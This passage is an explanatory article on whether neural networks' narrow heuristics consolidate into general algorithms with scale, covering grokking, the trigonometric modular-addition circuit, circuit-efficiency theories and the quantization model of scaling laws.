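# Do neural networks' heuristics consolidate into general algorithms with scale and training?

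## What counts as a heuristic, and what as an algorithm

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights through repeated small corrections on examples. Programmers choose the training procedure and the examples, but they do not write the method the trained network uses to solve a problem, and two networks that give the same answers may use different methods. Some networks apply one procedure that works in every case, as a pocket calculator does, while others rely on many narrow rules that each help in some cases. Researchers disagree about which of these training favours as networks get larger and are trained on more data and for longer.

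In this debate, a *heuristic* is a narrow rule that helps on inputs matching some pattern but gives no help, or a wrong answer, on others. A *general algorithm* is a single procedure that is correct over the whole domain of a task. A *bag of heuristics* is a collection of heuristics whose contributions add up to an answer without a single procedure behind them. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) uses the phrase to describe how several language models do arithmetic.

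The question arose in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Much of its theory describes an idealized agent with one consistent set of preferences and one procedure for choosing the action that should best satisfy them. Critics object that training does not produce such agents. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed an alternative called shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes the theory for humans, describing values as influences on decisions, activated by particular contexts and strengthened by rewarding events. A friend's smile, for example, reinforces the thoughts that led someone to visit. An interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023) contrasted "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Predictions about idealized agents apply to trained networks only to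 the extent that training produces something unified.

### How networks are built and trained

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. Each unit in a layer is called a neuron, and its output is called an activation.

Most language models are transformers. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that every component reads from the stream and adds its output back to it, so the final state is roughly the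 input plus the sum of all the contributions. A bag of heuristics fits easily into this design, since each rule can add a little to the scores of the answers it favours. A forward pass, which is one run from input to next-token prediction, has a fixed number of layers, and this limits how many steps it can perform in sequence.

Training starts from random weights. The training loss measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct ones. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, then adjusts all the weights accordingly. Many developers add weight decay, which shrinks each weight slightly at every step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. Researchers can compare copies of the weights saved during training, called checkpoints, to find when a mechanism appeared.

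A network generalizes within its training distribution if it does well on new examples of the kind it trained on, such as unseen pairs of three-digit numbers. It generalizes beyond that distribution if it does well on a kind of example that was left out of training, such as five-digit numbers.

### Three ways to add two numbers

A table of 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 entries can store the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. A wrong or missing entry affects only that sum, and the table can't supply a missing answer from neighbouring entries.

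Far fewer rules are needed when they overlap. For 226 + 68, the tens parts, 22 and 6, add up to 28, so a range rule raises the score of every answer from 280 to 298. A last-digit rule raises the score of every answer ending in 4. A parity rule raises the score of every even answer, which adds no information to the last-digit rule but serves as a backup. The output is the number with the highest total score. In total, 211 rules cover all million pairs: 199 range rules, 10 last-digit rules and 2 parity rules. But 284 and 294 satisfy all three rules equally, so the rules can't decide between them. Such ties occur for 90 of the 100 combinations of last digits. If the bag of rules picks between tied candidates at random, it is right 55% of the time and otherwise wrong by exactly ten.

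The missing information is the carry. If we split each range rule in two, according to whether the last digits add up to ten or more, the range narrows to ten numbers and the tie disappears. The bag then has 410 rules and answers all one million sums correctly.

Column addition works from right to left. In the ones column, 6 + 8 gives 4 and a carry of 1. In the tens column, 2 + 6 + 1 gives 9. The remaining 2 is the hundreds digit, so the sum is 294. The method needs a table of 200 entries, covering every pair of digits with and without an incoming carry, and an instruction to repeat the step one column to the left.

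| | Table | Overlapping rules | Column addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size for numbers up to 999 | 1,000,000 entries | 410 rules | 200 entries and a loop |
| Size for numbers up to 9,999 | 100,000,000 entries | 4,010 rules | 200 entries and a loop |
| Effect of one fault | One wrong sum | Errors across one band of sums | Errors wherever the faulty step comes up |
| 5,226 + 3,068, with no new parts | No answer | Last digit right, the rest arbitrary | Correct |

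Heuristics and algorithms differ by degree, in how much of the task each part covers and how often the method reuses it. Column addition contains a small memorized table, and the 410 rules include a crude treatment of the carry. On numbers up to 999, the larger bag and the algorithm agree on every input, so no test within that range can distinguish them. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) contrasts the guarantees available for algorithms and networks. An algorithm typically comes with a general guarantee, whereas even for sorting, researchers can only demonstrate that a network works on certain instances and certain larger sizes.

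### How researchers look inside

Outputs alone may not show whether a model is using a heuristic or an algorithm, so researchers search for the circuit behind a behaviour, a subset of the network's components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Their main tool is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) works through an example in which the researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activations with the saved ones. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. The result applies only to what differs between the two prompts, and only to prompts like those tested.

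The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a normal run tests whether it is necessary. If either of two components can do a job alone, corrupting just one changes nothing, so both appear unnecessary. This can mislead a search for heuristics, because heuristics overlap, as the parity and last-digit rules do. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components compensated for about 70% of a lost contribution.

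Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher sets a component's output to zero, or to its average, and measures how the network's behaviour changes. A drop in performance is evidence that the behaviour depends on the component, but it can also occur because ablation puts the network in a state it never normally enters.

Faithfulness scores a whole circuit. Nikankin and colleagues replace everything outside the circuit *c* with average activations and compute

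F(*c*) = (s(*c*) − s(∅)) / (s(*M*) − s(∅)),

where s is the correct answer's score relative to the top-scoring answer, *M* is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component averaged out. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the model. It locates the computation without saying what kind it is, since a lookup table can be as faithful as an algorithm. The number is also delicate: *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable changes in the ablation often shift it significantly.

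A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property, such as the carry, from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. To test whether they do, Barez and colleagues recommend following up with an intervention, such as erasing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

The circuit that researchers find can depend heavily on the settings they use to look for it. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small, an early language model, under 15,840 combinations of defensible settings. Of these, 7,561 yielded a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Of the two most common conclusions, one placed the behaviour in early layers and the other placed the same behaviour in late layers. This was one model on one task,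 and circuits of a given size did agree more than random ones would, but the result is a reason not to infer a mechanism from a single circuit.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, held the method fixed and changed the inputs. From five models, they extracted 75 circuits for copying a word from earlier in a sequence, using words of different rarity. Connections found for one rarity group worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. This suggests that the models used the same mechanism for rare and common words, even though the circuit diagrams differed. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy under one cue and to answer from a memorized mapping under another, and the tests found two mechanisms. Mahale's circuits, by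 contrast, also behaved differently from one another, so different diagrams don't always reflect one underlying computation, and swapping parts between conditions gives better evidence than comparing diagrams.

### Tests that separate a bag from an algorithm

The addition example suggests four tests. The simplest is *coverage*, which means trying as many inputs as possible and studying the mistakes. Errors of exactly ten, clustered where the last digits add up to ten or more, suggest range rules without a carry. A perfect score is less informative, as the 410 rules show.

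*Longer inputs* are a harder test for a bag of heuristics, because narrow rules can't easily explain success on numbers far longer than any in training. Failure is ambiguous, because a network may have learned a sound procedure for three columns of digits but lack the layers to repeat it for ten.

A third test is whether different problems use *shared components*. Damage to the 6 + 8 step in column addition harms sums of every size, while damage to the range rule for 280 to 298 doesn't affect sums in the 700s. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, call reused structure unified and scattered structure fractured. They compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one trained by gradient descent and one produced by Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search. Although the outputs matched, the evolved network was close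 to unified internally and the trained one was fractured. They hypothesize that conventional training similarly splits a concept such as addition into disconnected pieces for different contexts. One reason to expect this, given in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), is that unified solutions are rare among all the solutions to a problem. Networks that draw one picture are very different from language models, and the extension to large models is still conjecture.

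*Description length* is how much it takes to write the method down. Two hundred entries and a loop are shorter than 410 rules, which are much shorter than a million entries. Nobody knows how to read the shortest description off a network's weights, but Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, measures it indirectly by how quickly the network learns a related task. A network that computes 2x + 2 needs one adjustment to reach 4x + 2 and two to reach 4x + 4. A network that computes 2(x + 1) has identical outputs at the start, but needs two adjustments to reach 4x + 2 and one to reach 4x + 4. A memorized table needs every entry changed. Morrison trained two small networks on the same mapping from different random starts, and one then learned 4x + 4 faster while the other learned 4x + 2 faster.

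None of these tests is decisive alone. In small networks where a complete search is possible, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several algorithms could each match the same network's internal states.

### Four outcomes and the pressures behind them

Suppose a network adds three-digit numbers using a bag of 410 rules, and its developers enlarge it and train it further. Under *consolidation*, the network learns something like column addition, which replaces the rules. Under *accumulation*, it keeps the 410 rules and learns thousands more. Under *composition*, it builds new skills out of ones it already has, for instance a multi-column adder out of single-digit sums and a carry detector. Under *externalization*, it writes the sum out column by column, so that each forward pass computes only one small step and later passes read the earlier results from the text. The outcome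 could differ between tasks in the same network.

"Scaling up" also covers several changes that may have different effects. More parameters (weights) leave room for more rules, which reduces the need for a compact method, but they also leave room for a general circuit to form beside the rules. More data requires a larger table, since each new pair needs its own entry, while column addition handles new pairs without any change. Longer training on the same examples gives weight decay time to shrink redundant parts of the network after the loss is low. Reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out answers and whatever led to rewarded ones is strengthened, favours any method that produces such answers, including long written working.

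Developers usually increase parameters and data together, so comparing a small old model with a large new one doesn't show what caused any internal change. Experiments that vary one factor at a time and then examine the network's internals give stronger evidence.

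## The case for consolidation: general circuits that replace memorized answers

The clearest examples of consolidation come from very small networks that learn a single arithmetic task. Researchers can vary one factor at a time in these networks and explain almost everything inside them. They have watched the networks memorize their training examples and then, without any new data, replace the memorized answers with a procedure that works on every input. Supporters of the consolidation view argue that the pressures behind this change also act on larger models.

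### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of mathematical tables. Many of the tables used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With modulus 97, for example, 90 + 10 is 3. The researchers trained each network on part of a table and tested it on the rest. They replaced every number with an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

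In their best-known run, the researchers trained a network on half of the division table modulo 97. It answered almost all the training examples correctly within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until step 100,000. Stopping the run at step 10,000 would have suggested that the network could only memorize. It needed close to 1,000,000 steps to get almost all of the other half right. The researchers called this delayed generalization *grokking*.

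The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose closer together. Weight decay also helped. With it, the network needed less than half as many examples as with most other changes to training. On some tables, no network generalized within the time allowed. One was x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where even training on 95% of the entries was not enough.

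### A circuit that adds by rotation

A jump in test accuracy shows that a network has changed, but not how its method has changed. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the method used by a network that had grokked. The network was a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs.

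The network treats each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It first converts each input *a* into two coordinates, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the coordinates of *a* and *b* using two standard identities:

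cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, the network scores each candidate answer *c* as cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This score reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens only when *c* is the correct sum.

With a modulus of 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 9, which wraps around to 2. At frequency 1, each number is one seventh of a turn further round the circle than the one before. The coordinates of 5 are −0.223 and −0.975, and those of 4 are −0.901 and −0.434. The first identity gives (−0.223 × −0.901) − (−0.975 × −0.434), or about −0.22, and the second gives about 0.97. These are also the coordinates of 2, because nine sevenths of a turn ends at the same place as two sevenths, so wrapping needs no separate step.

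| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score at frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

A single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but the margin shrinks as the modulus grows. At modulus 113, the closest wrong candidate scores 0.998. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong candidates, so adding the scores across frequencies widens the margin, as the last row of the table shows. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

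The circuit adds up scores from five frequencies, each of which ranks the correct answer first on all 12,769 inputs. This distinguishes it from a bag of heuristics, which it may resemble, because a range rule for sums from 280 to 298 helps with only some inputs. The circuit is general over its task, but the task is narrow. Its angles are fixed for modulus 113, so it can't add modulo 114.

Several tests support this reading of the weights. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, 433 responded mainly to a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosine terms, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the discarded part of the scores had slightly hurt performance. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the sines and cosines,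 the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Once the researchers knew the finished circuit, they looked for it in earlier checkpoints using two measures. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when they keep only the five frequencies in its output, and it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when they remove those frequencies. It stays low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

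These measures divide training into three phases, counted in epochs, or passes through the training data:

- *Memorization* lasts until about epoch 1,400. The network fits the training examples without using the five frequencies.
- *Circuit formation* lasts until about epoch 9,400. Training and test loss barely move, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, so the network is shifting from memorized answers to the circuit.
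- *Cleanup* lasts until about epoch 14,000. The total size of the weights drops sharply as weight decay removes what is left of the memorized answers, and test loss suddenly falls.

The general circuit therefore develops gradually and is largely in place before the network's test score improves, so a flat score can hide a change of mechanism. Until cleanup removes the memorized answers, they interfere with the network's output on unseen inputs. This closely matches the definition of consolidation, since the general circuit forms alongside the memorized answers and then replaces them.

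Researchers can define these measures only after they have understood the finished circuit. Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the controlled setting in which this approach has worked most completely, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't predict when a network would make the transition.

### Why the general circuit wins

Once a network has memorized its training examples, its training accuracy can't improve, so better accuracy can't explain why the network keeps changing. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the general circuit replaces the memorized answers because it produces larger logits with the same parameter norm.

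Their argument starts from two opposing forces. A network gives each answer a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Even when the correct answer already has the highest logit, raising it further makes the network more confident and lowers the loss a little. Larger logits usually require larger weights, however, and weight decay penalizes those. The network in effect minimizes

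prediction loss + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²,

where the parameter norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. Suppose two circuits both give correct answers on the training examples, but one produces larger logits for the same norm. Varma and colleagues call that circuit more *efficient*. Gradient descent can then lower the total by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other.

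On this account, grokking requires three conditions. The task must allow both a circuit that generalizes and one that memorizes. The generalizing circuit must be more efficient, and it must also be slower to learn, or the network would never go through a memorizing phase. The researchers checked this in a simplified simulation where gradient descent adjusted the strengths of two ready-made circuits. With all three conditions met, the simulation reproduced the delayed fall in test loss. The test loss never fell when they made the generalizing circuit less efficient, and the delay disappeared when both circuits learned at the same speed.

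Memorizing becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because storing each new example takes additional weight, while a general circuit needs no change. Suppose, for illustration, that each stored example adds 1 to the sum of squared weights and that an equally confident general circuit adds 1,000 in total. Memorizing then requires a smaller sum than the general circuit for 300 examples, but a larger one for 4,000. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two are equal, here 1,000 examples, the *critical dataset size*.

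To test this, they trained networks to use only one kind of circuit. They trained pure memorizers on random answers, which no rule can predict. They trained pure generalizers on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the output came from the trigonometric circuit. As the dataset grew, the memorizers needed a larger norm to reach a given logit, but the generalizers did not. The results varied considerably between random starts, and the most efficient memorizers were more efficient than some of the generalizers, so the critical dataset size differs between networks.

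### How consolidation can reverse

If efficiency determines which circuit a network uses, then reducing the training data should reverse the result. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already generalized would return to memorizing if they continued its training on few enough examples. They called this *ungrokking*. They trained networks on the full table until test accuracy reached 100%, then continued training on only a small part of it. When that part was below a threshold size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero.

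Neural networks often forget old skills while learning new ones, usually because the new examples require something different. Here the researchers had only removed examples, and the general circuit answered all the remaining ones correctly. They also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy, because it doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient. The curves for different strengths almost coincided. The researchers found the same pattern on other arithmetic tasks.

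Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both, which the researchers called *semi-grokking*. Of 200 runs on training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with clear semi-grokking, and the run they present in detail settled at a test accuracy of 83%. This is weaker evidence than ungrokking because the theory allowed for semi-grokking but didn't require it, and the researchers suspect that many of these runs would have generalized completely with more training.

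Ungrokking shows that a network keeps a general circuit only as long as training continues to make it more efficient than memorization. For a large model, this suggests that the total amount of data may matter less than the number of examples a particular rule covers. A model could use a general procedure for a common pattern and memorize the answers for a rare one, even if both follow equally simple rules.

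The argument from efficiency also has a gap. Varma and colleagues write that their account of the sharp transition relies on there being no circuits in between the memorizing and generalizing ones, but a bag of heuristics is such an intermediate. Once a network has all 410 addition rules, it needs no new ones for further sums in the same range. More data therefore makes a memorized table less efficient, but not the bag of heuristics. Column addition is still shorter than the full set of rules, which may give it an advantage, but a smaller one than it would have over memorized answers. The grokking experiments show a general circuit replacing memorized answers, but they don't show that one would also replace a good set of heuristics.

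### Rival explanations of grokking

Ziming Liu and others (2022) offered an early alternative explanation for the delay, that a good representation of the inputs, such as positions on a circle, is hard to find. In their addition task, a network generalized once it had enough data to determine the representation. Varma and colleagues object that this doesn't explain semi-grokking, because the network should have either found the representation or not.

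*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) focuses on the size of the weights. Training loss plotted against the norm of the weights is typically L-shaped, because any sufficiently large norm allows the network to fit the training data. Test loss is U-shaped, because networks generalize well only within a middle range of norms. A network that starts with very large weights can fit its training data immediately, but it generalizes well only after weight decay shrinks the weights into that range. Using this idea, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Varma and colleagues consider this result compatible with their own, because large starting weights are one way to delay the general solution.

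A third account distinguishes two ways of learning. In *lazy* learning, the network's features, the intermediate quantities it computes from the input, hardly change, and the network fits the training data by combining the features it started with. In *rich* learning, the features themselves change to suit the task. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that grokking occurs when a network fits the data lazily and develops useful features only later. For this to happen, they argue, the initial features must suit the task poorly, the network must begin in the lazy regime, and the dataset must be large enough to allow generalization but small enough that test loss doesn't simply follow training loss.

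This account has since gained support. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) mathematically derives the two stages, in which the network quickly approaches the lazy solution and then drifts slowly among solutions that all fit the training data. *Position* (2025) attributes grokking to a poor starting point, which researchers can avoid by shrinking the initial weights or enlarging the target values. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) links generalization on modular addition to a geometric pattern that feature learning produces. None of this conflicts with the trigonometric circuit. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) connects this account to the circuit by describing how the pressure that remains after the network fits its data can reshape the features from which a general circuit forms.

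The role of weight decay is more contentious. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization (a method that discourages complicated solutions). But the famous run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers an explanation for many of the failures to grok without regularization. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, they round the correct answer's probability to exactly 1 when its logit is far enough above the others. With a single rival answer and standard 32-bit numbers, a lead of about 17 is enough. The loss then becomes exactly zero, and training stops before the network has generalized. With a more stable way of converting logits into probabilities, the researchers got networks to grok the usual tasks without regularization.

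This counts against any theory in which the weights must shrink. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) points to further counterexamples, including one from Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues in which a network's parameter norm rose while it was learning to generalize. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, grokking can occur with no weight decay. Varma and colleagues had already accepted that their explanation was incomplete for this reason. They suggested that gradient descent has a built-in tendency with a similar effect, and that weight decay adds to it. That would explain why the transition usually comes later without weight decay, but they did not test the idea.

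Other work shows that delayed generalization does not by itself imply a change of mechanism. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and other methods that contain no circuits to replace. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved a linear model exactly to show how the delay arises. Some combinations of weights have no effect on the model's answers to training examples but distort its answers to new ones, and only weight decay removes them. When weight decay is weak, removing them takes time proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), where β is the momentum (how much of each update carries over to the next), η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. For β = 0.9, η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, the expression equals 10,000 steps, and halving the weight decay doubles it. The model generalizes after a long delay without learning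 any new procedure.

By 2026, researchers had not agreed on what causes grokking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that it has no single universal cause and that the delay may depend mostly on weight decay in one experiment and on the amount of data in another. Most of the rival theories address why generalization comes late, rather than why a general circuit replaces memorized answers. On modular addition, the evidence for replacement comes from analysis of the weights, so it does not depend on which theory of the delay is right. On other tasks, a late rise in test accuracy is a reason to look inside the network, but it does not establish that a general circuit has replaced memorized answers. Whether anything similar happens in language models has to be tested separately.

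### The wider argument: training favours short programs

Supporters of consolidation see grokking as one case of a general tendency. If training favours compact solutions, a model with enough data and computing power should replace its many special cases with one procedure, because the procedure has a shorter description.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) applied this reasoning to AI systems that choose actions. In a sufficiently varied environment, a list of the right action for each situation would be very long. Training methods tend to favour simpler solutions, so they should favour a compressed one that exploits the structure of the task. One such solution is a general search procedure, which considers possible actions and selects the one that scores best by some internal objective. A system that works this way is close to the idealized agent of alignment theory,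 so the argument is one reason to expect training to produce unified agents rather than collections of context-dependent habits.

Zach Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) makes a broader version of this case. It describes deep learning as a practical way of searching for simple programs that explain the data. The ideal version of such a search is Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction from the 1960s that considers every program that fits the data and gives shorter programs more weight. In the standard form, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. No computer can do this exactly, but Furman hypothesizes that gradient descent achieves something similar by a very different route.

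As evidence, Furman cites the trigonometric circuit and more general facts about deep learning. In one experiment, researchers trained the same image-recognition network on real labels and on random ones. It could fit both sets, but it generalized only from the real labels. The network had enough capacity to memorize, so something other than limited capacity led it to a solution that worked on new images. Under the hypothesis, larger models do better because extra parameters make a compact program easier to find, and a preference for simplicity then selects it.

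Researchers widely accept that deep networks have some preference for simplicity. A commentary from the University of Oxford likens this preference to Occam's razor, but notes that the razor has many versions and that the one networks use has been hard to identify. Researchers disagree about whether the preference is strong enough, and of the right kind, to produce general algorithms.

The main objection in the comments on Furman's essay is that gradient descent can miss a compact solution. The commenter's example is parity, in which a network sees *n* bits and must report whether an odd number of *k* particular bits are 1, without being told which bits count. A programmer could write the rule in one line, but the time a network needs to learn it grows roughly as *n* to the power *k*. With 50 bits, that is 125,000 for *k* = 3 and almost 10¹⁷ for *k* = 10. The commenter also recalled an experiment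 in which a network had to combine the answers to several simple image questions in this way. Learning stalled at about four questions, but it worked with up to 20 when the network also received the correct answer to each one.

Furman largely agreed, and added a stronger example. A pseudorandom function is a short program whose output looks random to anyone who lacks its key. Someone could write one directly into a network's weights, and an ideal Solomonoff-style learner would find it. Gradient descent can't find it unless the cryptography that depends on such functions is insecure. Furman argued that a theory of deep learning must therefore describe the path training takes, and that what a network learns early affects what it can learn later.

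This concession considerably weakens the argument for consolidation. The argument now predicts that training will find the shortest program it can reach by small improvements, rather than the shortest program overall, and nobody can yet list which programs are reachable. For example, the rule behind the table for x³ + xy² + y fits on one line, yet the networks that Power and colleagues trained memorized the examples and never learned the rule.

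Another commenter questioned whether program length means anything here, since every network of a given design has the same number of weights, and suggested that it might be better to talk only about simple functions, meaning simple relationships between inputs and outputs. Furman answered that weights can be redundant or inactive, so the program a network effectively runs may be much smaller than the network. Two networks can also compute the same function and still respond differently to further training, as Morrison's two small networks did. But Furman acknowledges that the program inside a network has no precise definition. That makes the hypothesis hard to test. Clean circuits count in its favour, while Furman attributes messy ones to the limits of present tools, comparing researchers to neuroscientists who try to understand a game console by probing its transistors.

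A preference for simplicity leads to a general procedure only when the task has one. Furman argues that networks generalize because they favour simple solutions and because many real tasks have them. Addition modulo 113 is an extreme case, since one short rule produces all 12,769 answers. Much of what a language model learns has no such rule. For example, no rule for deriving a country's capital from its name is shorter than a list of the capitals, so even an ideal search for short programs would find one that stores each capital separately.

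## The case for accumulation: skills added in order of frequency

On the accumulation view, much of what a language model knows and can do is like a list of capital cities, where learning one entry doesn't help with the next. Scale helps because it lets the model learn more separate items, starting with those it needs most often to predict text. This view is attractive mainly because it offers an explanation of *scaling laws*, the formulas that relate a network's loss to its number of parameters, amount of training data or number of training steps.

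These formulas are usually power laws, in which multiplying the resource by a fixed factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. For example, if loss is proportional to N^(−0.083), where N is the parameter count, every tenfold increase in N cuts the loss by 17%. The curves are smooth and predictable, yet some individual abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow.

### Smooth curves from sudden steps

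Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth curve is the average of a great many sudden steps. At each step the network acquires a *quantum* (plural *quanta*), an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill that it either has or lacks. Their quantization model rests on three hypotheses:

- Many prediction tasks break down into a list of quanta, and a network's performance depends only on which of them it has learned.
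- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Scaling up takes it further down the same list.
- The frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law, so a few quanta come up constantly and a very long tail of them comes up rarely.

A scaling law follows in a few lines. Number the quanta *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most used to the least used. The probability that a random sample needs quantum *k* is

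p(*k*) = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where the positive number α sets how quickly use falls off, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Assume that each sample needs only one quantum, and that learning this quantum lowers the average loss on the sample from *b* to *a*. A network that has learned the first *n* quanta then has excess loss only on samples that need a later one:

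L(*n*) − *a* = (*b* − *a*) × (p(*n*+1) + p(*n*+2) + …) ≈ (*b* − *a*) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^(−α).

The last step replaces the sum with an integral, so excess loss (loss above the floor *a*) is proportional to n^(−α). Michaud and colleagues show that several other assumptions about *a* and *b* lead to the same law, or nearly the same.

Suppose α is 1. The most-used quantum is then needed for 61% of samples, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. Once the network has learned the ten most-used quanta, the remaining ones are needed for 5.8% of samples, and once it has learned a hundred, for 0.6%.

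The tail is much heavier for language models. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083, which means that a network must learn roughly 4,200 times as many quanta (2^(1/0.083)) to halve its excess loss. If their model is right, a network that has learned the million most-used quanta still has about 30% of the excess loss it started with.

### From quanta to parameters, data and steps

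Nobody can count a network's quanta directly, so Michaud and colleagues assumed that each quantum takes up *C* parameters. Under this assumption, a network with N parameters has room for N/*C* quanta, and excess loss falls as N^(−α). The network cannot learn skills further down the list, however long it trains.

For data, they assumed that a network needs some minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a quantum. With D samples, it can learn every quantum for which D × p(*k*) is at least τ. If τ is 1,000, the network needs a billion samples to learn a skill used in one sample per million. Because p(*k*) falls as k^(−(α+1)), the number of quanta the network can learn grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), and excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The same exponent applies to training steps if the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p(*k*).

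For α = 0.083, the exponent for data and steps is about 0.077. Halving the excess loss would take about 8,500 times as much data, twice the factor needed for parameters.

### Five hundred parity tasks

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with 500 known skills, which they called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of 600 bits. One of the first 500 bits is on, and it indicates the subtask. Each subtask is to compute the parity of its own three bits among the other 100, and the network has to learn from examples which three. They set α to 0.4, which makes the most common subtask about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest, and trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons.

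The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped sharply. The drops came at different times, roughly from the most frequent subtask to the least, and the average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly. Increasing the size of the network or dataset had a similar effect, with networks going from failure to success on each subtask around a rough threshold of size or data.

Sudden steps can therefore add up to a smooth power law if the data have the right structure. The researchers built that structure into the experiment's data, so the result can't show whether ordinary text has it.

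### How well the model fits language

Michaud and colleagues next measured the loss of seven language models from the Pythia series, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. The exponent of 0.083 comes from six of these models. They left out the largest, which did not fit the curve.

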